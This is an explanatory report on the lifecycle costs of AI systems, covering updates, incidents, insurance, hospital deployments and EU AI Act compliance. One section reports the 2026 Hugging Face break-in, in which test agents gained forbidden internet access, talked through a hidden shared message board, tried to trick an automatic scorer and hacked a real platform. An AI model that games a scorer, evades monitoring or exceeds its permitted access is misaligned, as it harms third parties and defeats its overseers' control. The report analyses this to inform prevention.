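The agency updates the assistant every four months, or three times a year. The figures are invented.

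| Item | Cost per update | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to prompts, guidance and software | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Requalification labour | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $120,000 |

This is one cent per conversation, or 20% of the yearly serving cost. All of it is labour and belongs under *M* in the lifecycle formula. Requalification labour is counted only here, while the testing line already covers the computing for automated test runs. The spending on updates excludes the $120,000 a year in staleness losses, which is an estimate of harm. The staff who write the guidance make small corrections between updates as part of their ordinary work.

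At $100 an hour, each update takes 400 hours, or 50 working days for one person. Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days includes only about 43 working days, so the agency would need at least two people to replace a model in that time. It should also try to combine the replacement with one of its three planned updates, since a fourth update would raise the yearly cost to $160,000.

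## What do incidents cost, and how do they belong in a budget?

Testing, monitoring and regular updates make failures rarer, but some will still reach the public. An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes, or nearly causes, harm or loss. The costs come from preparing for incidents, handling them, and the losses themselves. Preparation costs about the same every year. The costs of handling and losses are harder to budget for because they can be zero for years and then exceed the cost of building the system.

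### Readiness, handling and loss

An organisation is ready for an incident when somebody answers an alert at night, knows what to do and has the means to do it. That takes on-call staff, practice exercises, and a tested way to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. It also helps to agree in advance when to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest priority is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Because they don't have to prove harm first, some pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

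The enquiry assistant handles about 33,000 conversations a day. If it were switched off and one person in ten phoned instead, at $5 a call to the agency, a day's shutdown would cost about $17,000. The agency also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the vendor, such as a plain web page of current deadlines.

Handling an incident means stopping the fault, finding its cause, identifying and notifying the people affected, and dealing with lawyers and regulators. The loss is whatever the incident destroys or takes away, including what people outside the organisation lose.

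### Four cases with published sums

| Case | System | Published sum |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Models that estimated house prices | $304 million write-down in one quarter; $881 million loss on home-buying over the year |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Fixed formula for calculating welfare debts | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, about A$751 million of it collected |
| Air Canada, ruling in 2024 | Chatbot on the airline's website | C$812 |
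| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Language model used in writing a report | About A$98,000 refunded from a A$440,000 contract |

Zillow, an American property website, used machine learning to help decide what to pay for houses it planned to resell. It closed the business in November 2021 after buying many houses for more than it then expected to recover. Its chief executive said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected. AI was involved in the $881 million loss, but that figure also includes the ordinary costs of buying and selling houses, and press reports described managers raising offers to win more purchases. No test could have predicted the market, but a rule that slowed buying whenever recent forecasts missed by too much could plausibly have reduced the loss.

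Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, involved no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The software did what its designers intended, so it would have passed ordinary accuracy tests, but the method was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. A legal review with the power to stop the project would probably have prevented almost all of the loss.

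The A$1.76 billion is not what Robodebt cost the government, because the government never collected much of that money and refunds only returned what it should not have taken. The government also agreed to pay compensation of A$112 million in a 2020 settlement and a further A$475 million in 2025. None of these sums measures the loss to families who told the commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

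The Air Canada case is the closest to the enquiry assistant. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, while another page of the same website correctly said they could not. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees. It did not settle what kind of software the chatbot used, but comparing the chatbot's answers with the published policy would probably have exposed the error. The sum was small because only one person claimed. If 4,000 people had relied on the same answer and won the same amount, the bill would have been about C$3.2 million.

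Deloitte did assurance work for Australia's employment department, reviewing a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Its report cited publications that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a language model, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. A person checking the references would have caught these errors cheaply. Checking 150 references at ten minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $2,500 at $100 an hour.

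All four cases became public through company accounts, an inquiry, a tribunal or a government contract. Incidents that organisations settle privately may be quite different.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, did not pay them, and had the right to redact their report. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's repairs or how it had run its own investigation.

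The test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have worked separately and without internet access. Many unintentionally received impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around, so they gained nothing.

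Better assurance could very plausibly have prevented this incident. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked accounts on the platform and searched it for vulnerabilities as early as May. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the package store, and security staff rebuilt it. Passing on what the OpenAI team had noticed would have needed no new technology, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed.

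OpenAI also had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of what the agents had done. Screening the tasks might also have helped. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

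### What the break-in cost

OpenAI has not published a total cost, referring only to "great cost and delays." For two weeks, it stopped one kind of training on models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. Its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), also lists outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

*50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab, puts OpenAI's spending on examining its agents' activity in the incident at half a million dollars a day. It reports that there were 50 petabytes of evidence to search and that more than 100 organisations were warned. At that rate, the examination would cost $15 million in a 30-day month. Storing 50 petabytes would add about $1.25 million a month at the 2.5 cents per gigabyte assumed for the enquiry assistant's logs.

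Some of the new costs will continue. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It has also connected the monitors to round-the-clock alerts and, according to its technical report, is developing tools to stop tests across the company.

After a security incident, Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace passwords and access keys, and hire forensic specialists, while its own staff worked around the clock. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. It advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it, which would add little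 to a readiness budget.

The size of Hugging Face's loss is unknown. The attackers reached five customer datasets. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had not agreed by late July. That figure is a demand, so it gives little indication of the damage.

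Legal costs could become the largest part of an incident's cost. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be $3.5 million in total. If a misleading statement counted once for each of a million users, it would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

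OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lends this some support, noting that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. A separate suit reported in September seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says that suit has no merit. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) expected the company's handling of the affair to affect the opening price. A lower price would cost the company's owners far more than any of the published sums, but the effect of one incident would be hard to separate from everything else that moves a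 share price.

### Surveys of AI losses

Detailed cases are scarce, so budget planners may turn to surveys. Three from 2025 are IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the *Responsible AI Pulse survey* by the accounting and consulting firm EY, and *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* by the technology company Infosys.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result | What the sponsor sells |
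|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Staff of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Detection, notification, response and lost business | Average of $4.44 million per breach | Security software and services |
| EY | 975 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Executives' own estimates of losses from AI-related risks | 99% reported a loss; average of $4.4 million | Advice on managing AI risk |
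| Infosys | About 1,500 executives | Problems with AI over two years, as judged by the executives | 95% reported at least one | AI and technology services |

The IBM and EY averages are almost the same but do not confirm each other, because they cover different things. IBM's covers all data breaches, and only 13% of the organisations, or about 78, reported a breach involving an AI model or application. EY's covers many AI risks, including breaking regulations, biased results and setbacks to environmental goals. An executive can blame AI for a missed environmental target even if no system failed, and EY did not check the estimates against company accounts.

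IBM's method is more careful, because researchers at the Ponemon Institute calculated the cost of each breach by adding up the costs of the activities it involved. But every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen. Its average also excludes the very largest breaches. IBM reports that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. To judge whether controls help, we would also need to know how many organisations without a breach lacked them.

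All three sponsors sell services that a high figure makes more attractive. This is a reason to look closely at the definitions, though it doesn't make the figures false. None of the surveys gives the yearly chance that a particular system will cause a loss of a given size, which the agency needs for its budget.

### Expected loss

The usual way to put an uncertain loss into a yearly budget is to multiply its frequency by its size:

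Expected yearly loss = incidents per year × average loss per incident

Four incidents a year at $15,000 each cost $60,000. A 5% yearly chance of losing $2,000,000 has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The first figure will be roughly right in most years, but the second will be wrong every year because the agency will lose either nothing or $2,000,000.

Past records are a poor guide to such losses. The table shows what the agency's records could contain after the assistant's five years if the 5% is correct and stays the same each year.

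| Large losses in five years | Probability | Average yearly loss in the records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $0 |
| One | 20% | $400,000 |
| Two or more | 2% | $800,000 or more |

The true average of $100,000 appears nowhere in the table. More than three in four agencies would see no large loss, and their managers could easily conclude that they didn't need to budget for one. But five years without a large loss is weak evidence that the risk is low, since an agency with a 45% chance of one each year would still go five years without one 1 time in 20. By the rule of three, an agency would need about 60 years without a large loss to show that the chance is below 5% a year.

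A hundred similar agencies would expect five large losses a year between them, so by pooling their records they could learn more in one year than a single agency would in decades. This works only if their systems fail independently. If all the agencies rent the same model, one bad update could harm all of them in the same week.

The average size of a loss is as hard to estimate as its frequency. If nine incidents cost $50,000 each and a tenth costs $10 million, the average is $1,045,000. Without the tenth, it is $50,000. A short record will usually miss the rare event that accounts for most of the average, and a short record that includes one will make such events look too common.

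An agency can instead build its estimate from a scenario. It asks how many people could receive the same wrong answer before anyone notices, and what each of them might lose. For the enquiry assistant, suppose a wrong deadline causes 4,000 people to miss a payment and the agency compensates them with $400 each, or $1.6 million in total. Tracing and contacting them, legal advice and outside help add $400,000, which brings the loss to $2 million. The 5% remains a judgement, but staff can challenge each part of the $2 million separately.

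### Reserves and insurance

A reserve is money set aside for a loss that may come later. If the agency saves $100,000 a year, it will have $500,000 after five years, a quarter of the cost of one large incident. If the incident happens in the first year, the reserve will hold only $100,000. The expected loss is a fair yearly charge for the risk, but saving that amount each year doesn't provide enough cash to pay for a large incident. A government could solve this by keeping one reserve for many projects, since most of them will not have a large loss in the same year.

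Insurance works similarly, with the insurer holding the pool. The premium has to cover claims, administration, profit and the insurer's own risk of a bad year. If the insurer pays out 60 cents of each premium dollar in claims, insuring the $2 million loss would cost about $167,000 a year. The agency would pay about $67,000 a year more than its expected loss for protection against a sudden bill. This might be worthwhile for a small company that could not survive a $2 million loss, but a national government has less reason to buy it.

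Buyers also need to check whether a policy covers AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, but some insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed policies specifically for errors by AI systems.

Neither a reserve nor insurance prevents harm, although an insurer may demand tests before it offers cover. Neither compensates people who lose money but never complain. An agency that buys insurance should replace the insured part of the expected loss in its budget with the premium, because including both would count the same risk twice.

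### The enquiry assistant's incident line

All the figures are invented. The agency spends $35,000 a year on on-call pay, $16,000 on two exercises and $9,000 on testing the off switch and the fallback page. It expects four minor incidents a year, each requiring 100 hours of extra work at $100 an hour and costing another $5,000 in corrections and compensation.

| Item | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|
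| Readiness | $60,000 |
| Four minor incidents at $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 5% chance of a $2,000,000 loss | $100,000 |
| Total | $220,000 |

This comes to 1.8 cents per conversation, or 37% of the yearly serving cost. In the lifecycle formula, the readiness money belongs mainly under *M* (labour) and the other $160,000 under *E* (failure). The 100 hours are on top of the reviewers' hours in the monitoring line. The total excludes harm that the agency never compensates.

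The agency would spend $120,000 in a year without a large incident and $2,120,000 in a year with one. The yearly budget line depends heavily on the 5% chance of a large incident. At 1% it would be $140,000, and at 10% it would be $320,000. Faster detection would reduce the loss. If monitoring exposed the wrong deadline after 2,000 people had missed a payment instead of 4,000, compensation would fall by $800,000 and the yearly budget line would fall to $180,000.

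## What have hospitals measured?

Hospitals have published some of the most detailed accounts of the work that AI systems need after launch, but Wang and Wang found that these accounts seldom include costs. Their October 2026 review covers 12 deployments of AI for hospital paperwork, scheduling and information. The reports on all 12 describe work that staff did or were responsible for after launch, but only one puts a value on that work. Only two give any information about spending, and in both it is incomplete.

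The 12 out of 12 figure doesn't show how common such work is, because Wang and Wang included only deployments that reported it. Counts of corrections are also a poor guide to cost, because several small wording changes might take less time than checking one doubtful diagnosis. At UCI Health in the United States, 73 clinicians made 1,804 edits to 200 AI-drafted notes, or about nine per note, but the researchers did not time the edits.

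### Hours saved in Taiwan

The only deployment with a figure for staff time is in Taiwan. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the notes that nurses pass on to the next shift. A nurse checks each draft, revises it if necessary and confirms it. In September 2024, before the hospitals began using Gemini, a note took an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December, the average was 1.17 to 2.54 minutes.

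Chen and colleagues estimate that using the model saved 474 to 981 hours a month across the three hospitals. At $10 an hour, that time was worth $4,740 to $9,810, while the model cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run. They do not count the saved time as a budget saving, which would require cuts in staffing or overtime.

Cutting either would be difficult. The hospitals had more than 1,800 nurses, so the time saved comes to between 15 and 32 minutes per nurse a month, or about a minute a shift, which a manager can't remove from a rota. The hospitals were also so short of nurses that they were running 2,195 acute beds instead of 2,675 by May 2025, so any spare time probably went to patients. That use of the time may be worth more than $10 an hour, but it doesn't free up money to pay for the model.

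The real saving may be larger than Chen and colleagues estimated, because they multiplied the minutes saved by the number of patients, about 22,000 a month. Nurses write a note for each patient on every shift, which adds up to at least 107,000 notes a month. At the average saving of 63 seconds a note, the total would be about 1,900 hours. However, the comparison relies on only one month of earlier data, and the running cost excludes the cost of the staff who wrote the prompts, connected the systems and now support them.

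Most of the remaining cost is nurses' time. Nurses had to read every draft, so the flag rate in the monitoring formula is 100%. They revised between 51% and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. In October, review and revision took about 1.7 minutes a note, or 3,000 hours in total. At $10 an hour, that is $30,000, 16 times what the model cost that month. This did not add to nurses' workload, because they used to spend much longer writing the notes themselves. The time estimate is rough, because review accounts for 87% of the time in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that the researchers applied a fixed ratio instead of timing the review separately.

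### No extra review in Freiburg

Review does not always increase when a hospital starts using AI. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) covers a year in which 27 junior doctors at a German eye clinic wrote 15,615 discharge letters. An AI tool suggested how to continue a sentence, and the doctor could accept the suggestion or keep typing. A senior doctor then reviewed each letter and sent it back until it was right.

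The average number of reviews per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors who used the AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others. There was no sign in the study that AI added to senior doctors' work, but the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, so AI may not have reduced their work either. The AI users' writing speed rose by 7.2 words a minute, compared with 2.6 for the others.

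The doctors chose whether to use the AI, and 13 of the 16 in the comparison group had tried it and stopped. The doctors who found it least helpful may therefore have left the AI group before the comparison began. The study also counted rounds of review without timing them.

Even so, it is the most direct evidence on whether AI adds to review, and it has a plausible explanation. Senior doctors at the clinic already read every letter a junior doctor wrote, so the AI required no new reviewers. An agency whose staff already approve each outgoing letter might also need no new reviewers. The enquiry assistant's answers go straight to the public, so its reviewers are an additional cost.

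### A fault that the dashboard missed

UW Health, a university health system in Wisconsin, tested software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how 20 clinicians used it for three and a half months before a larger trial. Staff had simplified the note template and removed an automatic list of the patient's diagnoses. The accuracy of the diagnosis records then fell from 79% to 35%. Such errors can lead insurers to refuse claims because the note no longer supports the diagnosis.

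A manual review of 797 visits revealed the problem. After the team restored the list and trained the clinicians, accuracy returned to 80%. The fault was in the hospital's template, so testing the AI model alone would not have found it.

UW Health also automatically measured how often clinicians used the software, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. None of these changed by a statistically significant amount when the new template came in. These measures were cheap to collect, but they didn't show whether the notes were correct.

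Professional coders, who translate medical notes into billing codes, spent 598 hours checking whether the notes were correct. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would cost about $30,000. If they spent all of that time on the 797 visits, they averaged 45 minutes per visit, compared with 3.6 minutes for each of the enquiry assistant's conversations. By the end of the period, the clinicians were spending 21 minutes less a day on notes than at the start. For 20 clinicians that is seven hours a day, so it would take about 85 working days to save as many hours as the coders had spent, slightly longer than the period itself.

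The team decided it could not continue manual review for the 66 clinicians in the trial, so it built a checker from a language model. The checker's scores for the records' compliance with the rules had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores. But it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes the coders found, and covered only the ten most common diagnoses. A hospital that relied on it would still need coders to check a sample.

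### The price of an audit at Stanford

Stanford's audit of two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 344 hours of work, according to Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports the same duration but only 115 hours, which is the average for each of three parts of the hospital system.

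| Setting | Hours spent | Estimated hours if repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 145 | 100 |
| Cancer wards | 88 | 43 |
| General hospital medicine | 111 | 81 |
| Total | 344 | 224 |

At $100 an hour, the first audit would cost $34,400 and a repeat $22,400. One person could do the first audit's 344 hours of work in about nine weeks, but the team had to wait for access to data and for replies from doctors. An organisation that needs an audit before launch should therefore allow much more time than the work itself takes.

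The models predicted which patients were likely to die within a year, so that doctors could talk to them about their wishes. To avoid waiting a year for the outcomes, the auditors asked doctors whether each patient's death would surprise them. In the two settings where the auditors had to send out requests, they spent 44 to 51 hours organising these and a reward of chocolates, while the doctors spent six or seven hours answering. The audit found that one of the models had missed all 13 Hispanic men on the cancer wards whom doctors considered at high risk.

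Published figures for putting a model into use are higher. Ferrum Health's *Explore your AI Deployment Cost* uses $202,000 per model and attributes an estimate of "over $200,000" to a Stanford article in the journal NEJM Catalyst. The figure as quoted does not separate testing from other work. Ferrum also benefits from a high figure for the alternative, because it sells a platform that it prices at $44,250 per model. *Machine Learning in Health Care* gives $220,000 for a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis, but this includes developing the model. Both sums belong under *F*, the set-up cost in the lifecycle formula, and do not cover the years that follow.

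### When nobody owns the work

Hospitals lack yearly figures partly because many have not given anyone the job of monitoring. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), the source of the interviews that Wang and Wang cite, found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. Most of the experts interviewed were in the United States. One expert described a laboratory computer system that gave wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

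The experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed tended to see monitoring as someone else's job. A computer scientist thought it was not a researcher's role and that hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed. A legal expert said that relying on doctors to catch every error was like leaving only the goalkeeper on a football pitch. Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals have a reason not to look for harm, since they may escape liability for harm they did not know about. The experts were found partly through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how monitoring gets neglected than of how often it happens.

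Routine checks find problems where hospitals carry them out. KFF Health News describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. According to the lead researcher, it failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes. A hospital without such checks would have spent less on monitoring, and its accounts would not have shown the failure. Low recorded spending may therefore mean that monitoring is cheap or that nobody is doing it.

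Payment is part of the problem. At a meeting of hospital technology leaders, one said that tools for flagging urgent scans had brought permanent training and compliance duties that were missing from the original business case (DHInsights, *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch*, 2026). *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that medical AI may raise costs without improving results because regulation, payment and business models are so poorly coordinated. Two of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought vendors should compensate hospitals for their feedback, for example through a discount.

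### Closing a hospital chatbot

In Wang and Wang's review, the only direct evidence on permanent withdrawal comes from a chatbot at a Southeast Asian government hospital with about 2,000 beds. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) covers the chatbot's history through to its withdrawal. Staff used it to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In a pilot in the emergency department, it cut the time to find a roster from two or three minutes to as little as five seconds. The hospital launched it more widely in December 2023, with 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff.

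Data rules required the hospital to run the chatbot on a secure government cloud, which had substantial monthly fees. Staff in each department had to upload and update the chatbot's content on top of their other duties. After the launch, an outside agency began to vet every upload, which caused delays. The hospital then replaced its roster software, and the new version could not connect to the chatbot, so the chatbot lost the information that people looked up most.

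After a year, the hospital had to decide whether to double the number of licences. Its innovation team compared the low use with the cost of licences, hosting and support staff, and recommended shutting the chatbot down. The hospital did so on 28 February 2025, less than 15 months after launch, and moved its users to existing systems. Meetings to review the project and discuss the exit continued after the shutdown.

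Yeow and colleagues give no cost figures, so the cost of withdrawal remains unknown even in the best-documented case. Wang and Wang also cite a survey of British health service staff after an AI tool for chest X-rays was removed. The survey found that withdrawal created logistical work, but only 21.4% of those invited replied. Wang and Wang recommend that contracts and pilot plans state in advance who will do the work of withdrawal, and that hospitals fund a transition period.

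Early closure also makes every earlier cost harder to recover. The enquiry assistant's $1,500,000 build adds 2.5 cents to the cost of each conversation over five years, but would add 10 cents if the assistant closed after 15 months.

### What carries over to other sectors

The chatbot is the closest hospital case to the enquiry assistant. Both belong to public bodies that bought a system to answer questions from official information, and any agency may change its data rules or replace software that the system depends on. The case also casts doubt on the update budget's assumption that staff will correct the assistant's guidance between updates as part of their ordinary work, because the hospital's departments had little reason to do this. If ten departments each needed two hours a month for this work, the time would be worth $24,000 a year at $100 an hour.

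Other organisations can also copy how the better studies separate hours, the value of those hours and cash. The amounts don't apply elsewhere, because the $10 an hour reflects nurses' time in Taiwan and the coders' hours in Wisconsin reflect American billing rules. Hospital staff can also correct a draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a member of the public who asks about a deadline usually can't tell when the answer is wrong.

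The evidence is narrow even within health care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how medical AI performs or is managed after development. Evidence from live use came mainly from wealthy countries and radiology.

### The enquiry assistant's withdrawal line

The agency has no published cost to start from, so it estimates the work directly. All the figures are invented, including the rate of $100 an hour for staff time.

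| Item | One-off cost (invented) |
|---|---|
| Review and exit plan, 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Exporting, archiving and deleting records, 200 hours | $20,000 |
| Checking the replacement and redirecting users, 400 hours | $40,000 |
| 6,000 extra phone calls during the change, at $5 each | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 |

Spread over five years, the $100,000 comes to $20,000 a year, or about 3% of the yearly serving cost. But the agency will spend the money when it closes the assistant, which may be sooner than it plans. If it saved $20,000 a year and had to close the assistant after 15 months, it would have only $25,000.

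## What does regulation add to the bill?

A careful organisation might choose to do all the testing, monitoring and repair described so far. A law can make some of this work compulsory and add duties that few organisations would take on by themselves, such as preparing documents for inspectors. Only the extra work is a cost of the law. Regulators usually estimate it along these lines:

Added cost = number of firms × (hours × hourly wage + purchases) × (1 − share they would do anyway)

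Suppose 1,000 firms each spend 300 hours at €40 an hour, plus €8,000 on services, to comply with a law. The total cost is €20 million. If the firms would have spent 40% of that without the law, the law adds €12 million. Officials call that 40% "business as usual", or the baseline. It is the hardest number to find because, once a law applies, nobody can observe what firms would have done without it.

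### What the European estimate contains

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess students or help employers choose staff. The best-known estimate of its cost, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), predates the final text. Researchers from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote it for the European Commission while the Commission was drafting the law. They assumed an average AI system worth €170,000, listed the tasks each of five requirements would involve, and priced the time at €32 an hour.

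| Requirement | Hours a year | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | €1,190 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 |
| Total | 343.0 | €10,977 |

Purchases and extra staff add €18,300: €500 for data, €5,000 for outside security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time post. This brings the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. More than 60% of the total comes from these three round figures rather than from the detailed count of hours.

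Some of the inputs look low. At a workshop Renda and colleagues held, most of the experts thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. At €64 an hour, the total would be about €40,250, or 24% of the system's value. The €5,000 for security testing is meant to cover 30 hours at €200 an hour, which would cost €6,000.

The 17% is also easy to misread because it compares a yearly cost with a one-off price. An owner who paid €29,277 every year for five years would spend €146,000, or 86% of the system's €170,000 price. But when Renda and colleagues projected costs for the whole EU, they divided each year's investment in AI by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, and in effect charged each system for only one year.

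Regulation adds two more costs. The first is a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. Renda and colleagues estimate that this costs €23,000 if an outside body does it, including €4,800 for 150 hours of preparing documents. They took the 150-hour figure from an earlier study of laptops. Under the final law, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves.

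The second is a quality management system, the written procedures a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) gives the study's figures as €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The five-year total is €550,000 to €687,000, three to four times the value of the reference system. A small firm with one product would have to bear all of that on the one product, but a firm with ten such systems could spread the cost and pay €55,000 to €69,000 for each, provided upkeep did not grow with the number of systems.

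### The €31 billion dispute

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, turned these estimates into a much-repeated headline. The study's highest projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, so the figure fairly clearly comes from them. Those projections assume that the law covers every AI system in the EU and that no firm already does any of the work it requires. Renda and colleagues also published projections without these assumptions.

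| Assumption | Highest projection, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no work already done | €31.3 billion |
| Only high-risk systems, at 10% of the total | €3.1 billion |
| High-risk systems, less what firms would do anyway | €2.4 billion |

CEPS objected to both the scope and the baseline, and the scope matters far more. The 10% is an assumption, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Mueller points out that the draft law named uses in more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors. CEPS replies that the law covers particular uses, such as systems that grade students or decide on admission in education, and not whole sectors. Even if 35% of all systems were high-risk, the total would be about €8.5 billion, little more than a quarter of the headline figure.

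The deduction for business as usual is weaker than the one for scope. Renda and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how much firms were already doing. They assumed that no firm could avoid more than half the cost, gave the IT industry the full 50%, and ranked other sectors by how heavily they used data, which left transport with less than 6%. They then let the deduction grow to an average of 36% by 2025, partly because firms would get used to their new duties. Practice may well make compliance cheaper, but that saving doesn't belong in a deduction for work firms would have done without the law.

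Mueller's claim about small firms was better supported. The press release says that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, or about 40% of profits for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. CEPS calls this too high, but suggests that Mueller added two figures from the study, €330,000 and €71,400. The sum is a fair upper limit on first-year costs for a firm that starts with no quality management system. But many firms already have something in place. Renda and colleagues heard that most established makers of medical devices have such a system, though they would have to pay to upgrade it.

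### Estimates since the law passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Half to three-quarters of this, €223 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission assumed that the duty costs each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year. That money pays for staff training, and most of it would not go to testing or monitoring systems.

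Delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready would save another €68 million to €204 million. Without standards, firms must work out what the law requires, which the Commission estimates would raise costs by 34%. The estimate rests on 44 survey responses from companies that had volunteered to comply early. Of those who answered this question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest could not say. Counting the first group at 80% and the next two at their midpoints gives an average of 34% only if those who could not say are counted as expecting no increase. If they are excluded, the average is 57% and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million.

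The Commission also wants to let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which until now has been open only to the very smallest. It expects about 7,000 more companies to benefit. It lists this among the changes whose savings can be estimated but gives no estimate, although quality management was the largest cost in the 2021 figures.

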